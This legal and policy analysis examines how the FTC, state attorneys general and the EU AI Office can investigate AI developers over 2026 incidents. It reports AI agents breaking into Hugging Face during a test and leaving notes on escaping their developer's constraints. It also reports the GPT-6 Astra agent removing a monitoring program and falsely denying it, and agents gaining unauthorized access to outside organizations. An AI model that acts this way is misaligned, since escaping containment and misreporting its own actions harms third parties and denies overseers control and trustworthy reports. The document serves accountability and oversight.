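A company that objects to a demand must first discuss the problem with FTC staff. Many disputes end there, with a narrower demand or a later deadline. Otherwise the company can petition the commissioners to limit or quash the demand, normally within 20 days of receiving it. The commissioners seldom agree, since they are reviewing their own agency's work. The petition also becomes public, which is a good reason not to file one if the investigation is still secret.

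If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Judges generally enforce it if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. OpenAI could argue that the Astra incident misled no consumer, but judges usually don't consider such arguments until the FTC brings a case. They are more cautious when a demand may infringe on free speech. In August 2025 a judge temporarily blocked a demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. The FTC appealed.

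The FTC can also take a company to court over a 6(b) order, and companies can petition to limit or quash the order, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025). The law firm adds that the FTC does not use the answers for law enforcement, although a 6(b) study can influence which cases the agency brings later.

A study is the better choice when nobody knows how common a problem is. The FTC could ask every major developer how often its agents falsely report finishing a task, without suspecting any of them of breaking the law. The developers would all answer the same questions under oath, so the FTC could also compare them in ways that a single investigation would not allow. But studies are slow. The FTC's study of social media and video streaming companies began in December 2020 and produced a staff report in September 2024. Its study of large AI partnerships took about a year.

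For a particular incident, a demand is nearly always better. Staff can use it to question witnesses and to warn the company to stop routine deletion of logs and other relevant records. It can also lead to an order that changes what the company does. But the investigation may end without the public learning anything. In 2023 the FTC used a demand to ask OpenAI about, among other things, ChatGPT's false statements about real people. The public knows this because The Washington Post obtained the document, and the FTC has apparently never announced a result.

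### The study of companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The commissioners voted 3-0 to study chatbots that act as companions, with particular attention to children and teenagers.

The companies had 45 days to answer, and within the first 14 they had to tell staff which questions they could not fully answer and who had the missing information. A company official had to swear to the report. Most questions covered the period from January 2022 onward.

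Besides asking about advertising, the FTC required each company to explain how it trained and tested its models, which risks it looked for before and after release, and which safeguards it considered but rejected. Each company also had to describe how it makes money from the time people spend talking to its chatbots. The FTC also asked about age limits, sexual conversations with minors and the use of personal data.

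Two of the requests would work well in a future study of deception. The FTC asked for a representative sample of what the chatbots said about their own accuracy, limits and risks, which it could compare with the companies' advertising. It also asked for the job titles and expertise of the people who approved each version for release. An investigator could use those answers to decide whom to question later. The FTC didn't ask for model weights in the order, and each company has a good deal of discretion in selecting its sample.

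The answers are largely confidential. The FTC reports confidential business information only in anonymous or combined form, and it must give a company ten days' notice before disclosing material the company has marked confidential. A staff report would normally be the first public result.

### The demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the investigation began before July 21, when OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, and that the intrusion did not prompt it. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) dates the start to the summer.

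On October 14 the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, each more than 50 pages long. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

The demands suggest that the FTC might build a case by comparing what a company promised in its marketing materials with what its incident records show happened. If a company advertised safeguards that its own engineers knew were failing, the FTC could bring an ordinary deception case without deciding whether a model's statements count as the company's own. The demands came six days before OpenAI disclosed the two monitoring incidents. They may still cover those incidents, depending on their time period and definitions, but the FTC has not published the documents.

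Then, on October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation also covers METR, the nonprofit evaluator. An evaluator's files could be very useful because they may contain an account of a model's behavior that the developer did not write. But METR depends on developers' cooperation for much of its access, and developers may share less if they expect the FTC to read what they share.

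### Limits on a federal case

The FTC Act exempts banks, airlines, telephone companies when they act as common carriers, and most nonprofits. If a bank's chatbot invents a fee waiver, the FTC cannot bring a case against the bank, but it could investigate the software company that supplied the chatbot. The nonprofit exemption does not stop the FTC from demanding evidence from METR as a witness.

The restrictions on fines and refunds are a bigger limitation. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. In 2021 the Supreme Court also held, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the agency could not use its usual route to federal court to obtain refunds for consumers. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to establish liability, but to obtain refunds without a settlement, it must usually win an administrative case first and then prove in court that a reasonable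 person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That is a serious obstacle when a model made the false statement and nobody at the company knew.

An order must also be specific enough to enforce. In 2018 an appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD because the order required "reasonable" data security without defining it. An order requiring OpenAI to stop its models from deceiving people could fail for the same reason. The FTC would do better to require particular measures, such as keeping agent logs for a fixed period or testing each new version for false reports of completed work.

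Outside researchers will probably see little of the evidence. Material that companies hand over in response to an FTC demand is exempt from public records requests, although the FTC can use it in court and share it with other law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential.

The FTC's priorities also depend heavily on the White House. President Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats in March 2025. An executive order directed the agency to write its July 2026 proposal about AI accuracy, and only two commissioners voted on it. Companies that settle with one administration may get relief from the next. In December 2025, the FTC cited the administration's AI Action Plan when it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.

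Political direction can also lead to aggressive enforcement. Walker reported that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson has accused AI companies of trying to frighten Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. Anthropic received the demand for testimony on the day it began pitching its shares to investors, and it had warned of disproportionate government scrutiny in its filing. The timing does not prove retaliation, and the FTC had been planning for weeks to question executives. But Anthropic's lawyers would certainly raise the timing if they asked a judge to block the demand.

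## Using the powers of state attorneys general

State attorneys general are the chief legal officers of their states and enforce consumer protection laws similar to the FTC Act. Unlike the FTC, they can usually seek fines for a first violation and do not answer to the White House.

State attorneys general also acted publicly against OpenAI before the FTC did. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue the company. On June 12, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of states. The subpoena's subjects included advertising, health data and minors, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). The FTC had begun its own investigation by July 21 but did not send its demands until October.

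### Why the states could act early

Every state has a general law against deceptive business practices, and most of these laws also cover unfair practices. They apply to nearly every kind of trade, so an attorney general does not need an AI statute to act.

California's Unfair Competition Law is among the broadest state consumer protection laws. It prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and because it covers "unlawful" practices, the attorney general can base a case on a violation of almost any other law. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, and a separate false advertising law allows another $2,500. Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act lists many prohibited practices and also bans other misleading or unconscionable conduct in trade. The maximum penalty is $2,000 per violation, and it applies only to knowing violations.

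These sums are small individually, but they can add up because courts impose them for each violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted the misleading communications and charged $1,250 for each. If a million Californians read a misleading safety claim and a court treated each reading as a violation, the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law alone would be $2.5 billion. A judge would almost certainly award far less, since the law requires judges to consider the seriousness of the misconduct and the company's finances. But the possibility gives a company a strong reason to settle.

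States that act together can also share evidence and the cost of experts, and they can put more pressure on a company than any one state could. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

### How an investigative subpoena works

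California's attorney general normally issues investigative subpoenas under Government Code section 11180 and the sections that follow it. The office can demand documents, written answers and testimony without first filing a lawsuit or getting a judge's approval. If a company refuses, the attorney general must ask a state court to enforce the subpoena. The judge applies roughly the same test that a federal judge would apply to an FTC demand. A company that disobeys the judge's order risks contempt of court. State law generally forbids officials to disclose subpoenaed records outside legal proceedings, so the public may learn little until the state sues.

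Alabama published its subpoena to OpenAI, which makes the procedure easier to follow. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) demands documents and cites section 8-19-9 of the Alabama Code. The attorney general's chief counsel issued it on August 20 without going to a judge, and the office sent it to San Francisco by certified mail. OpenAI had until September 14 to respond. Someone at the company had to swear that the search was complete and that OpenAI had withheld only legally privileged material, which it had to list. OpenAI also had to preserve relevant records and hand over anything it found later.

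Alabama would likewise need a court's help if OpenAI refused. The court would need jurisdiction over OpenAI, a California company, but OpenAI's business with Alabama users would probably be enough to establish it.

A company can also ask a federal court to block a state's demand as retaliation for protected speech. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped Texas's attorney general from enforcing a demand against Media Matters, the watchdog group that also fought the FTC. OpenAI would find it harder to make that argument against a demand for the logs of a hacking test.

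### From a letter to a lawsuit

On August 3, thirteen days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, 15 Republican attorneys general wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including records of earlier break-ins, everything about the unreleased model, and notes on escaping OpenAI's constraints that an agent had reportedly left for future versions of itself (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They also asked the company to stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it could run the tests safely.

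The attorneys general cited no particular statute in their letter and alleged only that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law. The letter could not compel OpenAI to do anything, but they warned in it that a court could punish the company for losing evidence. After receiving it, OpenAI could hardly argue that it had not expected a lawsuit. Such a letter is the quickest and cheapest first step for an investigator worried about routine deletion of logs.

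Alabama announced its subpoena on August 24. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes an investigation into possible violations of the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws. The subpoena's 16 requests cover many of the same topics as the letter. Alabama also asked for the names of everyone involved in the test and of every employee who had raised concerns about the safety of model testing, and those employees would be obvious witnesses.

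In one request, Alabama asked OpenAI for documents showing all the harm that anyone suffered from the intrusion. The state could not yet show such harm itself.

The subpoena is also better suited to obtaining emails than models. Alabama requested "all materials" relating to the unreleased model, which, read literally, includes its weights. But it asked for most records as page images, with spreadsheets and databases in their original form, and its technical instructions don't mention weights or any way to run the model. Most of the requests concern intrusions and safety testing, so they probably wouldn't cover an agent that lied about removing a monitor during ordinary coding work, as the GPT-6 Astra agent did in October. An investigator interested in deception should ask specifically for cases in which a model misreported its own actions.

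California served its own subpoena on September 30 and announced it the next day. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes it as part of a wider investigation of incidents involving OpenAI's models. Duball reported that the office wanted more detail on the models' security and the risks they pose. Attorney General Rob Bonta said developers had a legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks during testing as well as after release. His position bears on OpenAI's best defense under many statutes, which is that the Hugging Face agents were only being tested.

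OpenAI disclosed that it had sent incident notices to 100 third parties. A state that obtains a list of the recipients can check it for residents and local businesses, and could find an injured party, which Alabama lacked in August.

On October 14, eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate suits in state court under their own consumer protection laws. Suing under state law in state court helps keep the cases there. A state is not a "citizen" of any state, so OpenAI cannot move such a case to federal court merely because the two sides come from different places.

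According to the Associated Press, the states allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT underwent adequate safety testing. They also allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves, and that OpenAI's agents hacked companies and lied to users. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation and a pause in the testing of advanced models (Stan, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, 2026).

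The states still have to identify what OpenAI told the public, show that it was misleading, and establish what the chatbot and the agents did. OpenAI has responded that it built protections for children into ChatGPT and found nothing else comparable to the July intrusion. The allegations may all concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. That timing could weaken the case for new safeguards, though it would not excuse earlier deception.

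California sued OpenAI in mid-November, less than seven weeks after serving its subpoena. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Associated Press, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as health or safety.

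Florida had already combined these theories. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is suing Altman personally as well as the company, and that the lawsuit makes ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida asked for a temporary injunction on September 28, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026). An injunction could change how OpenAI operates well before a trial.

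### Whether a state needs an injured resident

A state can issue a subpoena without showing that a resident was injured. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency may investigate on suspicion alone, or just to check that a company is obeying the law. State courts generally give attorneys general similar latitude. Alabama's failure to name a harmed resident is therefore a weak reason to quash a subpoena meant to find out whether anyone was harmed.

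A state can also often win a deception case without identifying a victim. In the Johnson & Johnson case, California had to show that the marketing was likely to deceive, not that any patient had relied on it or suffered harm. Private plaintiffs under the same law must show that they lost money or property.

The harder problem for the states is identifying how their residents were deceived. An agent that uses a stolen credential at Hugging Face is not making a claim to anyone in Alabama. The state would do better to compare OpenAI's public safety claims, such as "universal monitoring", with the company's internal records, as the FTC may be doing. If OpenAI's engineers knew of serious gaps in the monitoring, a state could argue that the company misled every resident who was likely to see the claim.

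An unfairness case is harder. Many states borrow the federal test of substantial injury. Alabama has suggested that weak safeguards pose an "ongoing risk" to its citizens, but a court may find that risk too remote, given an appeals court's doubts about low-probability harms in the LabMD case. OpenAI could also argue that testing a prototype it never planned to sell is not trade or commerce. The states' best answer is that the company runs such tests to develop and sell other models. This is plausible, but it stretches laws written for dealings with customers.

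A public nuisance claim avoids some of these difficulties because the injury is to the public as a whole, but its reach is uncertain. California courts used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes, whereas Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to an opioid maker's marketing. The court will also need something to stop. Because the Hugging Face intrusion is over, California will need evidence that OpenAI's current testing still endangers people.

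The public evidence gives the states ample grounds to investigate the intrusion but only a weak consumer protection case over it. Their claims about what OpenAI told the public are considerably stronger.

### The federal threat to state enforcement

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. He told the Justice Department to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge such laws in court, for instance by arguing that they interfere with interstate commerce. The department created the task force in January 2026. Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to list such laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them.

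None of this repeals a state law. A president cannot preempt, or displace, state law by executive order alone. That requires an act of Congress or a valid rule made under one. The task force therefore has to persuade judges that a state law is invalid. General consumer statutes are hard to challenge because they apply to local and out-of-state companies alike and do not single out AI.

The order also directed the FTC to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The FTC responded with its July 2026 proposal on AI accuracy. But state consumer laws that prohibit deception do not require anyone to alter truthful outputs, and they have operated alongside the FTC Act for decades.

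Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released in June. The bill would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal standards, which state attorneys general could still enforce.

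On that wording, the states' general consumer statutes would survive because they don't specifically regulate AI development. The remedies states seek under them may be more vulnerable. If a judge granted Arkansas's request for a pause in testing, OpenAI could argue that the state was regulating development through a lawsuit. The Supreme Court has sometimes treated liability under general state law as a form of regulation, as in a 2008 case on medical devices. A penalty for misleading customers would be much safer than an order about how to train or test a model. Lawmakers who want to protect state fraud cases should expressly exempt general consumer laws.

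Supporters of a national rule reasonably point out that developers release the same model everywhere, while courts in eight states could order eight different sets of safeguards. A federal agency is also more likely to have engineers who can judge whether a test was safe. Trahan's office argues that the federal government can administer transparency, auditing and whistleblower rules better than the states.

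The states and their allies reply that Congress keeps proposing to remove state protections before it has put adequate federal ones in place. Forty attorneys general from both parties opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to drop it. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the 2026 draft would turn the current floor for state AI legislation into a ceiling. The FTC's dependence on the White House strengthens the states' case, because without state enforcement companies could wait for a friendlier administration.

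A single rule makes most sense for technical duties, such as how developers isolate dangerous tests or what they report. It is much less necessary for ordinary deception, because a company that doesn't mislead its customers complies with all 50 states' laws against it.

As of December 2026, neither the executive order nor any act of Congress on AI appears to have overridden a state's general consumer protection law. Older federal laws do limit these state laws in some industries. Since 1978, for example, federal law has prevented states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services, and the Supreme Court has applied that ban to state consumer protection laws. If an American airline's chatbot invented a bereavement discount, as Air Canada's did, a state attorney general would probably have to leave the case to the federal Department of Transportation.

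## Using the EU AI Act

In the European Union, an investigator can use a law written for AI. The AI Act expressly allows the European Commission to test a company's model, a power that neither the FTC Act nor US state consumer laws mention. But only a few of the Act's rules deal with deception, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents that led to its first use.

### Who enforces which part

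The Act treats models separately from the systems that companies build with them. For example, GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of tasks, while ChatGPT is an AI system that runs on such models. Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that also check products such as toys and machinery, enforce most rules for AI systems. The law firm Orrick (2024) expected these authorities to carry out most investigations under the Act.

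When the same company makes both the model and the system, Article 75 lets the AI Office supervise the system too. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, strengthened this role but left some areas, such as law enforcement and banking, to national authorities. A complaint that ChatGPT misled a user therefore belongs mainly with the AI Office, while one about an airline's chatbot belongs with a national authority, even if the chatbot runs on an OpenAI model. If that authority can't get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it.

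Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has also launched a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. Those companies could be valuable witnesses. For example, a firm that sells a coding assistant can compare the model's account of its work with what it actually did, across thousands of customers' projects.

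### The AI Office's powers over models

An investigation of a model normally starts with Article 91, which lets the AI Office request information from the model's provider. The office can ask for the technical documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance, which is broad enough to include agent logs, reasoning traces and internal emails. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company can let its lawyers answer, but it remains responsible for what they send.

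Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". EU competition law uses the same term for a request that a company can decline to answer without risking a fine, although a misleading answer can be fined. To compel an answer, the Commission has to ask again in a formal decision. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar process under the AI Act, where a company that ignores the first request receives a second and then risks a fine if it doesn't answer.

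Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply" the information, with no distinction between a simple request and a formal decision. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request. An investigator could therefore argue that even a simple request is binding. The Commission will probably still want a formal decision before fining a provider for not responding, and the provider could challenge that decision in the EU's courts.

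If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board that represents the member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, which in the Act means a large-scale danger from the most capable models, such as to public safety or fundamental rights.

The company must then give access to the model through an API, which lets other software send it instructions, or through "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The AI Office could give the model the Astra agent's migration task several hundred times and count how often it removes the monitor and denies having done so. Source code would be less useful, since a model's behavior comes mostly from its weights. Article 92 doesn't mention weights, but its wording is broad enough to support a request to run a saved copy of the model. The AI Office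 should insist on access to the exact version involved in the incident and to its reasoning traces, because an ordinary API may provide neither.

The AI Office can appoint independent experts to do the testing, and it will probably need them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect. A separate regulation, available on EUR-Lex, contains detailed rules for evaluations and fines.

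The AI Office can also draw on the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, leads Apollo Research, a nonprofit known for testing whether models deceive their developers. A majority of the panel can issue an alert about a systemic risk, and the AI Office can respond with an information request or an evaluation. If one third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information it needs for its own work, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

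Article 93 lets the Commission tell a company to correct a problem, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative, but the provision doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The Commission can require a company to reduce such a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". An investigator who wants a company to fix a deceptive model should therefore plan for an evaluation early. The company can avoid a dispute by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

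The maximum fine for failing to report an incident, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, also applies if a company breaks other rules on models, ignores an information request, gives misleading answers, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a measure. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, but it doesn't have to prove anything about the model's state of mind. If managers knew from their own tests that a model misreported its work and did nothing, negligence would be fairly easy to prove. Unlike the FTC, the Commission can impose a fine for a first violation.

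The AI Office has weaker powers over witnesses than the FTC. Orrick notes that the Act gives the Commission no direct power to conduct interviews, take statements or inspect offices, except where it acts as a market surveillance authority. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* reports that officials may question company staff, but nothing in Articles 91 to 93 obliges an engineer to answer. An investigator who needs to inspect a developer's offices would do better to base the case on a product such as ChatGPT, if there is evidence that the product itself breaks the rules.

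American developers may have less protection for their lawyers' advice than they expect. Orrick notes that in competition cases, the Commission can't collect a company's communications with outside lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area. Advice from in-house or American lawyers doesn't have that protection. If courts apply the same rule to the AI Act, the AI Office could demand an incident analysis that a US judge would treat as privileged.

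### What national authorities can do

Market surveillance authorities have some powers that the AI Office lacks when it investigates a model. Under the EU's general regulation on product checks, they can demand documents, inspect premises without notice and obtain products under a false identity. The last power suits chatbots well, because an official could pose as a customer, ask a shop's chatbot about refunds fifty times and save the answers before the company learns of the investigation.

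Market surveillance authorities have limited access to the technology. Article 74 gives them access to the documentation and the training and test data of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and education. They can also see a high-risk system's source code, but only if they need it to check that the system meets the Act's requirements and if other testing and documents have proved insufficient. Article 74 doesn't give them access to the source code of an ordinary customer service chatbot, because it isn't a high-risk system.

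Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, work with the market surveillance authority to obtain the documentation of many high-risk systems. If the documentation doesn't show whether a system violated someone's rights, they can ask that authority to organize technical tests. Suppose a hiring tool tells recruiters that it judged candidates only on experience when it actually marked down women. An equality body could use Article 77 to discover this, but it would need discrimination law to help the rejected candidates.

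A national authority can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days. JURIST reports maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for breaking the transparency rules.

### Which rules cover deception

The Act has no general ban on deception. The closest provision is Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

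It is unclear how much weight courts will give to "purposefully". A company could argue that the word excludes deception that nobody designed. A broader reading that includes such deception is more convincing, since a ban limited to deliberately built deception would miss most deception by AI models. Article 5 also covers techniques with the objective *or the effect* of distorting behavior, and under the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission accepts that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training.

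The requirement of significant harm is the bigger obstacle. An invented refund policy that costs a customer a few hundred euros will rarely qualify. A companion chatbot that persuades an isolated user to stop taking medication is a much stronger case. Article 5 protects any "person", not just consumers, so it could cover the programmer whom the Astra agent misled. However, nobody has shown that the lie was likely to cause significant harm.

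Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has required companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. Anthropic's staff knew that Claude ran their vending machine, so the blazer claim probably would not have violated the rule, but the same claim emailed to a stranger might. The rule also helps third parties, such as a restaurant that gets a call from somebody's AI assistant. But it doesn't cover other lies, so a chatbot that admits to being an AI can invent a refund policy without violating Article 50.

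Article 55 is more useful for deception inside AI companies. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, lists the ability to deceive and to evade human oversight among the possible sources of systemic risk. A company would violate Article 55 if it failed to look for such behavior or to respond to what it found, but a single lie would not be a violation. An investigator should therefore ask for test results, risk assessments and records of managers' decisions.

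| Who misleads whom | Article 5: manipulation | Article 50: disclosing AI | Article 55: systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company misleads the public | Rarely | Only if it passes off its AI as human | Not directly |
| Model misleads its user | If significant harm is likely | If the user doesn't know it is an AI | If the company neglected a large-scale risk |
| Model misleads its developer | Possible, but harm is hard to show | No | Best available rule |
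| Agent misleads a third party | Rarely | If it deals with a person who thinks it is human | If the company neglected a large-scale risk |

Article 55 is also the best rule for the Hugging Face intrusion, because the Code treats hacking and loss of control as systemic risks. Article 50 is barely relevant, because the agents were attacking servers, not talking to people.

The Act is weakest on false advertising. If OpenAI's claim of "universal monitoring" was misleading, no rule in the Act clearly prohibits it, and European authorities would have to rely on consumer law. The AI Office could still use an Article 91 request to ask OpenAI to explain the claim, and a false explanation could lead to a fine even if the original claim did not.

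### The first requests to developers

The AI Office sent its first requests on August 24, 2026, about three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that developers of some of the most advanced models had received them, but did not name the companies. Some developers received none because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

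Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with safety advice from outsiders. It also asked how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler, whose law firm represents model providers in the EU, added that the developers of the most powerful models got extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

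None of the published subjects is specifically about deception. The question about outside evaluators comes closest, because an evaluator may have seen a model misreport its actions and warned the developer.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the AI Office had since sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. The request to OpenAI concerned the Hugging Face intrusion, and the one to Anthropic concerned a model that gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), summarizing the Euronews report, notes that both companies had volunteered documents but the AI Office judged them insufficient.

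Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates these requests to October, citing Bloomberg. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) supports that date by reporting that the Scientific Panel had contributed questions since its special meeting on October 9. The AI Office's complaint about insufficient documents therefore probably explains the October requests and not the August ones.

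A company risks a fine if it leaves something out of its reply to a formal request under Article 91, but leaving the same thing out of a voluntary briefing does not violate that article. A formal request is also a step toward an evaluation, because Article 92 refers to information gathered under Article 91, not information shared voluntarily.

The AI Office asked both companies about all instances in which their models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessments and safety practices as a result. Asking for "all instances" is good because it stops a company from discussing only the incident that made the news. But an agent that removes a monitoring program during normal coding work has not obviously breached containment, so OpenAI could answer truthfully without mentioning either of the October monitoring incidents. The AI Office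 should ask separately for cases in which a model disabled oversight or gave a false account of its own work.

In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission has so far asked questions but has not formally accused either company.

### Whether the Act covers tests and unreleased models

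The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mainly on an unreleased research model, and OpenAI was testing them at the time. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model or system from the Act until a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

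Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also quotes him as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service. According to Scannell, the lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping from tests.

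The Commission disagrees. An official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, and Virkkunen has said that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

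The virus comparison is a good reason to have such a rule, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one. Placing a model on the market means supplying it to others as part of a business, and an agent that breaks into a server has not been supplied to anyone. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) argue that a system loses the research exemption once it operates in a real environment with real data, which gives the Commission some support. But they are describing a decision to put a system to actual use, not a loss of control during a test.

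The Act also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, but that doesn't settle the matter either. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the term refers to temporary trials with human participants and official approval. OpenAI had planned a closed test and did not seek approval for anything else.

The Commission has a better argument based on models that OpenAI already sells. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large training run as part of the same model's life cycle. If the unreleased model came from the same run as a model on the EU market, OpenAI's duties for the released model could extend to the test. Stanciuc reports a similar theory that the incidents could count as a failure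 to assess risk during internal research.

OpenAI could reply that the guidelines don't bind the courts and that Article 2(8) makes no exception for models related to a released one. If the research model came from an entirely new training run, OpenAI would have the stronger case. An investigator should therefore establish early which training run produced the model and whether the test also involved any released model.

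The Act's testing exemption is a poor fit for both October monitoring incidents, because OpenAI was using agents for real work. But that use was internal, and the Act, unlike California's SB 53, doesn't expressly mention models that a developer uses only inside the company.

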